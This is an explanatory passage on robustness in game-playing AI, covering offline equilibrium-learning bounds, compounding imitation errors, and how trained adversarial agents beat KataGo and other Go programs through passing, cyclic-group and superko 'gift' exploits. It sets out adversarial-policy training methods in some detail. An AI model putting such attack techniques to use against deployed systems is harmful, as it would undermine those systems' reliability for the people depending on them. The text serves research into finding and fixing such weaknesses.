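With unilateral coverage, learning is possible. Cui and Du's algorithm works backwards from the end of the game and estimates the value of each state separately for each player. It lowers a player's estimate for any combination of actions with few records, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{number of records}}$, so a combination with 100 records gets a tenth of the penalty of a combination with one. In a turn-based game, the combined exploitability of the resulting strategies is at most about

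$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S H^3}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded games, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the length of a game, and $C^*$ the largest visitation ratio over all one-sided deviations from equilibrium. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed level of safety, the number of games needed grows in proportion to $C^*$, so a deviation that is 1,000 times rarer in the data can make the dataset 1,000 times more expensive.

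Even for a small game with 1,000 states, ten turns and a ratio of 10, reducing exploitability to 0.1 takes roughly a billion games in the worst case over all games of that size. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state, whereas a neural network shares what it learns between similar positions. Sharing could greatly reduce the data needed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network generalises correctly to positions it has never seen.

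### How errors build up over a game

A game is a long series of decisions, so one bad move in an unfamiliar position tends to lead to another unfamiliar position. The clearest analysis of this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If the program disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, its total cost over $T$ steps satisfies

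$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's own cost and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square appears because the program has $T$ chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is as bad as failing at every step.

Errors can grow this way. Ross and colleagues describe an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with 0.1 if the program kept receiving correct inputs.

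DAgger lets the program act, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in them. The program then trains on all the data collected so far. This reduces the extra cost to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in the program's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the mistake is permanent, as losing a large group in Go often is, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

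AlphaZero-style training resembles DAgger, with search in place of the expert. The program trains on positions that its own moves lead to, so it gets practice dealing with its usual mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying human games. But the imitation learning theorems assume that the environment responds the same way in training and in use. In self-play, the opponent is a large part of the environment, so a new opponent can violate that assumption.

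A new opponent can also cause distribution shift sooner. An imitator with an error rate of 0.001 per step stays in familiar states until its first mistake, which takes about 1,000 steps on average. An opponent can take the game into an unfamiliar position on the first move, before the program has made any mistake.

Errors in value estimates can grow in a similar way. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015) studied games in which a reward one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much. They found that the final strategy's performance can fall short by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error in the value estimates. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that the program looks roughly 100 steps ahead, this multiplier is 19,800.

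### What self-play can do that fixed data cannot

Cui and Du's impossibility result applies to a learner with a fixed set of records, which can't correct its errors by collecting more data as a self-play agent can. If two copies have settled on row one and column one in Game B, the column player only has to try column two once to discover that it wins. Under the exp(value/0.2) rule used earlier, a copy that wrongly rates column two at −0.9 and column one at 0 still tries column two about once in 90 games. Each try wins and raises the rating, and the row player soon has to respond.

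Cui and Du's algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions with few records, because a learner with fixed data cannot test them. In self-play, the learner can keep playing, so it may do better to favour such actions and learn how good they are. AlphaZero's search does this to some extent through its bonus for moves with few visits, but that bonus is smallest for moves to which the network already gives a low probability.

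Zhao and colleagues proved that a learner that keeps playing can find a strategy that does nearly as well as possible against its worst-case opponent. Their proof covers policies built from a fixed set of features, which are much simpler than deep networks. It also assumes that training can restart as often as needed from a chosen distribution of states, and that this distribution is diverse enough to keep the concentrability coefficient small. The learner therefore still needs coverage, though developers can choose where its training games begin. Even under these assumptions, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

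Random exploration alone meets the requirement only technically. If noise gave every legal move at least a 0.1% chance in every position, every position would have some chance of appearing, and the visitation ratio would be finite. But if an opponent's plan needed 20 moves that the copies played only at that minimum rate, the ratio would be $1{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, and no training run could produce enough games to compensate.

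## How trained exploiters beat superhuman Go programs

In theory, a program can play almost perfectly against itself and still lose to an opponent who steers the game into positions it rarely sees in self-play. This does not tell us whether anyone could find such an opponent for a real program, especially one like KataGo that plays far better than any human. The most direct way to find out is to train one, and researchers have done this by building exploiters, agents trained only to beat one particular agent, called the victim.

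### Training against a frozen victim

In self-play, both sides change as training goes on. Exploiter training freezes the victim's network, so only the exploiter learns. The victim then becomes part of the exploiter's environment, like the dice in backgammon. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this as

$$T_E(s, a_E) = T(s, a_E, a_V), \qquad a_V \sim \pi_V(\cdot \mid s)$$

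Here $T$ gives the next state after both players act. The exploiter chooses $a_E$, and the victim's action $a_V$ comes from its fixed policy $\pi_V$. Only the exploiter is still learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies, and the optimal policy is the best response to the victim.

Training rarely finds the exact best response in a large game. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the result an approximate best response and explain that it gives a lower bound. If $\pi_E$ is the exploiter's strategy,

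$$u(\pi_E, \pi_V) - v^* \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi_V) - v^* = \text{exploitability}(\pi_V)$$

because the maximum covers every possible strategy, including the exploiter's. Suppose an exploiter wins 97.3% of its Go games, and the players take each colour equally often, so that the value of the game is 0. The exploiter scores 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 on average, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. An exploiter that loses every game proves nothing, since a better one might win.

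Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for Go, which has about $10^{170}$ decision points. Researchers have computed it for a two-player form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. For larger forms of poker, as for Go, they use lower bounds, which can depend heavily on how the exploiter works. Timbers and colleagues cite a fixed poker strategy whose measured exploitability ranged from about 0.5 to 3.8 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet), depending on which actions the exploiter considered.

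An exploiter for Go also needs a different tree search, because ordinary self-play search models the opponent as a copy of the program itself and would prepare the exploiter for the wrong replies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore used the victim's network inside the exploiter's search. This search follows the usual visit formula on the exploiter's turns and draws a move from the victim's own move probabilities on the victim's turns.

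The exploiter can predict the victim's moves from the victim's policy network alone. This is almost exact for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. A more accurate method runs the victim's full search each time the exploiter's search reaches one of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the exploiter uses 600 visits and the victim 4,096, each of the exploiter's moves takes about 2.5 million visits, so the researchers mostly used the policy network alone.

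The exploiter trains only on the turns where it moves, because training on the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim. Its network starts with random parameters and would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early KataGo networks and switched to a stronger one whenever the exploiter won more than half its games. Once it was playing the strongest network, they gradually gave KataGo more search. The exploiter could also learn from games it lost, because it used KataGo's extra training targets, such as which player ends up owning each point.

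### Earlier exploiters

Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against simulated robots that played games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. These victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against older versions of their opponents, while the exploiters trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A blocker from the original self-play training stopped the runner in 47% of games. The exploiter stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that disrupted the runner's movements. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same exploiter but did worse against the normal blocker.

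Blockers that moved at random or not at all were presumably also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1% of games. In the penalty game, the same kinds of opponents won between 30% and 50%. Distribution shift therefore does not always cause failure, and the exploiter's training mattered because it searched for the kinds that did.

The robots were not superhuman. Timbers and colleagues attacked a much stronger victim, a replica of AlphaZero that played Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the exploiter won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The replica had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength from indirect comparisons. They placed it somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

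### The passing exploit

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their first exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, which is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

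The exploiter secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, puts a few stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo then passes too, which ends the game. Human players would remove the exploiter's stones from KataGo's area as dead, but under Tromp and Taylor's rules those stones stop KataGo from scoring the empty points around them. Wu's relaxed version of the rules doesn't help, because KataGo's area is not yet secure enough for that version to apply.

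In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. A neural network could judge these positions accurately, since the exploiter's much smaller network predicted that the exploiter would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%.

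*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer scoring. It would indeed be useless in a normal game between humans. But KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, and the researchers had set it to play by them. Its optional features for passing in a more human way were off.

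A more serious limitation is that the exploit mostly fails once KataGo uses a little search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the exploiter's win rate fell to about 15%. The exploiter recovered to 88% by using the more accurate search, but dropped to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its permanently safe territory. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch barely affected KataGo's normal strength, but it often prevented the program from passing in a seki, a standoff where both players should pass because whoever moves first loses stones. Another exploiter learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched program.

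### The cyclic exploit

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version, they found a much more serious weakness. The new exploiter first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a large closed ring, called a cyclic group. The exploiter then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network badly overrates the safety of such groups, apparently because it misjudges their liberties, so it fails to defend the ring before the exploiter can capture it.

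The researchers' Go expert analysed one game in detail. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The exploiter started the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

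The exploit also works against the unpatched program, even with a great deal of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The exploiter used only 600 visits per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The exploiter's win rate at that level comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 83%.

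The results tend to be lopsided because one capture usually decides the game. In the sample games FAR AI published from the 10-million-visit match, the exploiter won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the exploiter, each the last in its game from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight.

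The exploiter later trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against 10 million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games against less search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

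Training the cyclic exploiter took about 2,220 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo's own searches used much of that compute. The exploiter needed only about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Self-play had not exposed the weakness, even over far more games, because both copies of KataGo made the same misjudgement. The exploiter's separate network learned from the results of playing against KataGo's actual replies.

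The adversary learned its final strategy in stages. About 220 million steps into training, it was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. By 270 million steps it was mostly capturing rings, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. Training against weaker victims probably helped, because partial versions of the strategy could beat them but would have failed against the strongest one.

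As the exploiter got better at beating KataGo's best network, it got worse at beating a much weaker early one. The researchers suspect that the early network made so many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead that it often saved its large groups by accident.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The exploiter was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict a different opponent's replies.

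A human who understood the strategy did much better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the exploiter's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else, the strongest program then on the online Go server KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Leela Zero therefore shared the weakness, and the exploiter may have won few games against it mostly because the exploiter predicted its replies incorrectly.

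Pelrine even won after giving the KGS program a nine-stone handicap, meaning it started with nine extra stones on the board. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic groups to beat the strong programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The exploit can't depend on an exact sequence of moves, because people can adapt it to different games and opponents.

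### Losing to amateurs

An exploiter might beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. This would still show that KataGo is exploitable, since no program plays perfectly, but it would not reveal a specific blind spot.

The cyclic exploiter is otherwise a very weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level.

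The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and even novices beat the exploiter, so no single scale of Go strength can explain the results. The novices won because they defended the kinds of groups that KataGo let the exploiter capture.

The comparison is imperfect because, when the exploiter played humans, its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it planned using bad predictions. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the exploiter often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

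### Whether a frozen victim is a fair test

An ordinary opponent cannot play a million games against an unchanging KataGo or consult its network about every possible reply. A human champion might also lose to someone with that much access, especially if the champion could not learn from the defeats.

However, the equilibrium guarantee holds even against an opponent with unlimited practice. If self-play had brought KataGo close to equilibrium, the exploiter would have gained little.

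Many real systems allow this kind of access. Anyone can download KataGo and run it privately for as long as they like. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. Wang and colleagues' exploiter could only give KataGo's network positions and observe the outputs, without seeing the network's parameters.

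Once someone has found an exploit, other people can use it too. Pelrine learned one from game records alone and beat a program that the exploiter had never trained against. Updating the victim does not necessarily remove the weakness. After KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training, the researchers trained the exploiter further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 visits.

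The objection is more convincing as a warning about interpreting the win rates. A 97.3% win rate measures how KataGo does against an opponent built to beat it, and has little to do with how often it fails in ordinary use. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before them.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

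Even the best human player still needs a head start to beat KataGo in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Few in the Go world had expected him to win the match, because KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals given the same handicap.

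The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to the newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

After losing the first game badly, Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He won both by protecting his lead and avoiding fights where he could. In the second game he chose the flying dagger, the opening that had troubled earlier Go programs, to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

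천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. Pelrine and others had already beaten it in unofficial games by using cyclic groups. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win by exploiting its blind spot.

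## Why Go networks misjudge shapes that are rare in self-play

KataGo judges most groups of stones better than any human, but it misjudges large rings. KataGo's author, David Wu, suggested in an online discussion of the cyclic exploit that the network learned a simple way of judging groups that works on almost every shape except a large ring. He thinks large rings were too rare in self-play for the network to learn a better method.

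### Counting around a ring

The KataGo networks in those experiments were convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and the ones right next to it. Information from further away has to travel one step at a time, over dozens of layers.

Under this limit, an easy way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of 3 arrives from the east, it passes 4 on to the west. A stone never sends a total back the way it came. In a row of stones, the total that reaches stone $i$ from one side after $t$ steps is

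$$R_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i-k}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the number of liberties next to stone $j$. Adding the totals from both sides to the stone's own liberties gives the estimate for the whole group.

Suppose a line of 12 stones has three liberties, each next to a different stone. The totals stop growing once they have travelled in from both ends of the line, so every stone ends up with the correct total, 3. The same happens in a group with branches, because every branch has an end.

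Now bend the 12 stones into a closed ring, just large enough to enclose a square of four enemy stones, and again leave three liberties. The ring has no end, so the totals keep travelling around it and pick up the same three liberties on every lap, in both directions. For a stone with no liberties of its own, the estimates are:

| Steps | Line of 12 stones | Ring of 12 stones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 6 |
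| 24 | 3 | 12 |
| 36 | 3 | 18 |

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, with room for 36 steps. If the ring has three liberties and the enemy stones around it have six, the ring is losing the race to capture. But the network would count 18 liberties for the ring, so it would evaluate the race as won and would not defend.

A trained network wouldn't follow this arithmetic exactly, since each layer learns its own calculation. Small rings should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the stones around a one-point eye and that shape is extremely common in training.

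### Two rules that usually agree

Wu describes the problem as a choice between two rules for counting a group's liberties. The correct rule counts the distinct empty points next to the group. The simpler rule adds up liberties outwards from each stone without turning back, and subtracts something when an empty point touches the group from several sides. To be correct on a ring, the simpler rule would also need to record which stones it had already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network and forget to mark the points already visited, so the code works on tree-shaped networks but fails on ones with loops.

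Ordinary games rarely show which rule is right. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in less than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Even in those games, the wrong rule can predict the result correctly. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu points out that a ring often survives anyway. An eye that would normally be false, because the opponent could force its owner to fill it in, can be real when the stones around it connect through the rest of the ring. If the network predicts that such a group is safe, the game result confirms the prediction.

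Misjudging the remaining cases barely raises the average training loss. Suppose vulnerable rings appear in one game in 1,000 and affect a tenth of the positions in those games. The network then misjudges one position in 10,000. The squared loss described earlier is at most 4 per position, so these errors add at most 0.0004 to the average loss. Training favors using the network's limited capacity on ordinary positions whenever that lowers the average loss by more than this.

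If rings appeared in only 0.1% of the roughly 57 million games KataGo trained on, that would still be 57,000 games. But the benefit of learning the correct rule depends on the share of the data that contains rings, so playing more games of the same kind would not increase it.

Wu is more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main cause, even if the details are wrong. He had no direct confirmation that the network uses the simpler rule.

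### Evidence that the ring itself matters

If the explanation is right, breaking a ring should remove the error even when the rest of the position stays the same. Wu tested this by editing many positions from the exploiter's games so that KataGo's stones still surrounded the inner group but no longer connected all the way round. The misjudgment consistently went away, whether the liberties were outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group.

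Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect inside the network. Each layer stores its results in grids called channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The researchers made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that one position in each pair had a closed ring and the other didn't. The change barely affected the score, the best moves or which groups were alive.

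When the ring was broken, two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 changed across the entire board. Earlier layers had no comparable change. The same channels stood out in a position from a real game and in one the researchers had built by hand. They changed less when the ring was safe anyway, and they did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the swapped stone was irrelevant.

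These channels also changed markedly in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. But the differences between the older and newer networks start growing several layers earlier, so the channels may only reflect an error made before layer 26. The comparison shows that the network responds to closed rings as such, but doesn't establish that it counts liberties twice.

A separate hand-written routine feeds liberty counts into KataGo's network, so the network doesn't have to compute them entirely on its own. In the hand-built pair, those counts were also the same with and without the ring. A miscount of current liberties may therefore not fully explain the misjudgment. The network could instead be overcounting eyes, or liberties that the group might gain later in a fight. Wu's explanation in the *Ars Technica* article about Go covers eyes as well as liberties.

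The evidence for scarce data is more direct. KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with rings, and within two months Wu saw a dramatic shift in the network's predictions, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others. The network was evidently capable of judging many rings better than it had. Wu also infers that rings must have been much rarer in ordinary self-play, or the network would already have started learning about them.

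Other programs have the same weakness. When Wu gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, which is also modelled on AlphaZero, all three badly misjudged the rings. But they all combine convolutional networks with self-play, so the results don't show which of the two causes the weakness.

### Testing a different architecture

Transformers offer a way to separate the two. Their attention mechanism lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part in a single layer, so liberty counts don't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. When Wu proposed the explanation, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

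In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, which divided the board into patches of two by two points. They trained it only on its own self-play. Earlier transformer programs for Go had learned from human games or from those of convolutional programs, and might have picked up their mistakes.

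The final network had 16 layers and took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 processor to train. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but the researchers estimate that it was about as good as the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and slightly better at 65,536. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer still misjudged rings. The original exploiter, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the exploiter won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring, in a game published on the project page *Vision transformer*.

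Including its earlier training against KataGo, this exploiter used almost five times as much computing as its victim. That matters when estimating how much computing an attack needs, but not when asking whether the weakness exists. The original exploiter's 2.5% is useful evidence that it does, because that exploiter plays ordinary Go like a novice and had no practice against transformers.

The new exploiter also did well against a small convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so the weakness it found was not peculiar to transformers. With more self-play training, both the transformer and the convolutional program became stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original exploiter. The transformer reached a higher playing strength before becoming vulnerable, so it may have been slightly more robust than a convolutional program of equal strength.

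The exploiter also beat the transformer on a 13×13 board, and the researchers built an 11×11 position with a ring that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. These results are evidence against the idea that 16 layers are too few to analyse a shape that stretches across a full board. If that were the problem, the transformer should do much better on small boards.

The experiment shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones with this blind spot. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in self-play, could still be right, because the transformer also saw very few of them. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board, but it could learn a rule based only on nearby stones if that rule fits almost all of its training games. The transformer's losses don't show whether it counts the same liberties repeatedly or has learned some other wrong rule.

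Tseng and colleagues conclude that the remaining possible causes are AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would evaluate rings correctly.

Architecture may still affect how bad the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu et al., 2024) compares two ten-block networks, one fully convolutional and one with three transformer blocks mixed in. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, so a difference in data can't explain the results.

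The researchers took 24 games between the exploiter and KataGo and started new games from positions that already contained a ring. Each network played 720 of these games against the exploiter, whose attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network. The mixed network also predicted ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

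These results are compatible with those of Tseng and colleagues. The exploiter had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the mixed network. Adapting had greatly raised its win rate against the pure transformer. Transformer blocks seem to make ring errors less common without removing them.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings.

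### The gift error

Rings are unusual, but a network can also fail on a common shape when a rule that almost never affects that shape does. Tseng and colleagues found such a case when they trained an exploiter against a KataGo network from December 2023. They call it the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

The error involves superko, the rule against recreating an earlier arrangement of the whole board. It goes like this:

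1. KataGo has a single stone and adds a second one next to it, leaving the pair with one liberty.
2. The opponent plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo now needs to capture the stone that the opponent just played. But this would restore the board to how it was before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. The opponent gets another move there, and a group that had been dead comes back to life.

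A human player would avoid this by not adding the second stone. Even without the superko rule, the gift wouldn't help KataGo.

KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks any move the rule currently forbids. That input is probably little help at step 1, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the next two moves and the network has to predict this in advance.

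The network apparently doesn't account for superko in these positions. It receives the rules as an input, but its raw predictions stay the same whichever version of superko is in force. Similar shapes come up fairly often in normal games, where the moves usually happen in a different order and superko has no effect. The most likely explanation is that the network learned that the shape is harmless, which is nearly always true, and never learned the exception.

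As with the two ways of counting liberties, the rules "this shape is harmless" and "this shape is harmless unless superko blocks the recapture" give the same answer in almost every training game, and the first is easier to learn. The network had seen the shape often, so a simple check for unfamiliar shapes would not have caught the error.

Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, although the exploiter was much less successful at steering them into the trap. The weakness had therefore probably existed for some time, and a year of extra training on rings had not removed it.

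### Why search helps only partly

Unlimited search would catch both errors, because it would play the moves out to the capture. In practice, search is limited, and the same mistaken network guides it. If the network rates a ring as safe, it gives the opponent's capturing moves low probabilities. It also scores every position before the capture as a comfortable win, so the scores don't steer the search toward the capture either.

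A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. When all moves seem equally good, the visit formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. Suppose the opponent needs three more moves to capture the ring, the network gives each of them 5%, and KataGo's replies are certain. The share of visits that reach the capture is

$$0.05^3 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

If the opponent needs four moves, the chance of finding the trap falls to one in 160,000, since each extra move makes it 20 times harder to find. This is probably why the exploiter learned to set deeper traps once it trained against KataGo with more search.

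Once a visit reaches the capture, the search sends more visits down that line because the capture is good for the opponent. The estimate of KataGo's position then gradually falls. Additional search therefore corrects the error if it finds the capture while there is still time to defend.

The exploiter wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better. Wang and colleagues point out that the exploiter also becomes worse at predicting KataGo's moves, and that KataGo may form fewer rings. Their tests on fixed positions, described earlier, avoid these problems because only the amount of search changes.

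KataGo chose a winning move in none of the ten positions with 1,600 visits, two with 5,000, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. More search helped, but with sharply diminishing returns.

The researchers also tested six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance. With 5,000 visits, KataGo got all six wrong. It needed 500,000 to get five right, and it failed on the sixth with a million before finding the winning move at 2.5 million. A human at KataGo's normal level would easily see such a threat. In the earlier tests, even a billion visits could be too few against the exploiter's deeper traps.

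Search can fix the gift error more easily because the whole sequence takes only two or three moves. The search soon reaches the point where the recapture is illegal, and applying the rules there corrects the network's mistake.

Training uses much less search. KataGo's full training searches grew from at most 1,000 visits in its original run to about 2,000 for later networks. Even with 2,000 visits, fewer than one search in four would reach the capture in the three-move example. If one visit returned a loss (−1) and the other 1,999 returned 0.98, the average would drop by 0.001, far too little to correct the network.

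## How performance falls as games move away from training play

Most unfamiliar games are milder than the worst cases that exploiters look for. An opponent may have an odd style, or someone may set up a strange position to test the program. Programs usually play worse in such games, but how much worse depends only loosely on how unusual the game is. TiZero, a football-playing agent, stayed ahead of weaker teams when players started in random places on the pitch, while an agent for a small territory game lost to an opponent that moved at random.

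Unusual positions are often hard as well, especially when people compose them as puzzles, so a high error rate on them may have little to do with the training data. Researchers can check this by comparing error rates on unusual positions and equally hard familiar ones. They can also train the same program on the unusual positions and see whether it learns to play them.

### Measuring distance

The agent's own policy gives the most direct measure. If an opponent plays moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in positions $s_1, \dots, s_n$, their average surprise to the agent is

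$$D = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A move that the agent would play 90% of the time contributes 0.1 to the sum, and a move it would play 1.1% of the time contributes 4.5. The formula takes an average because every long game is improbable. An agent that always picks evenly between two good moves has a one-in-a-billion chance of playing any particular sequence of 30 moves. Its own games would score 0.69, so an opponent's moves are unusual only if they score well above that. A single decisive surprise can barely change the average, so it helps to look at the least likely move too.

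A position that someone set up by hand has no moves leading to it, so researchers can instead count how often it occurs in training. But almost every middle-game position in chess and Go is new, so the count is almost always zero, whether the position is ordinary or bizarre. Researchers therefore count how often a feature occurs, such as a closed ring of stones or a third queen, and the result depends on choosing the right feature. In KataGo's gift error, for example, the shape was common and only the order of the moves was rare.

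Some researchers can only estimate how close a position is to the training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses such an estimate and lists it as a limitation.

Games with changed rules or starting layouts can be roughly ranked by their distance from the training game, but there is no scale for measuring that distance. For example, chess with a shuffled back row is closer to normal chess than a game in which White has 36 pawns and no king. AlphaZero is normally designed for an environment that stays the same after training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) found in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* that combining a few simple modifications considerably improved its performance when the environment did change, even with little search.

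An agent can do well in situations that were extremely improbable in training. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes an action-game agent that fights in whatever style a player requests. The chance that exactly two styles would be active together in training was about $10^{-16}$, yet the agent generally did well when asked for two compatible ones. It also did well against a flying enemy, although none of the 19 enemies in its training could fly. It had presumably learned most of the necessary skills separately. Its opponents were enemies built into the game, so this is evidence about unfamiliar situations in general rather than about self-play.

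### KataGo against perfect endgame play

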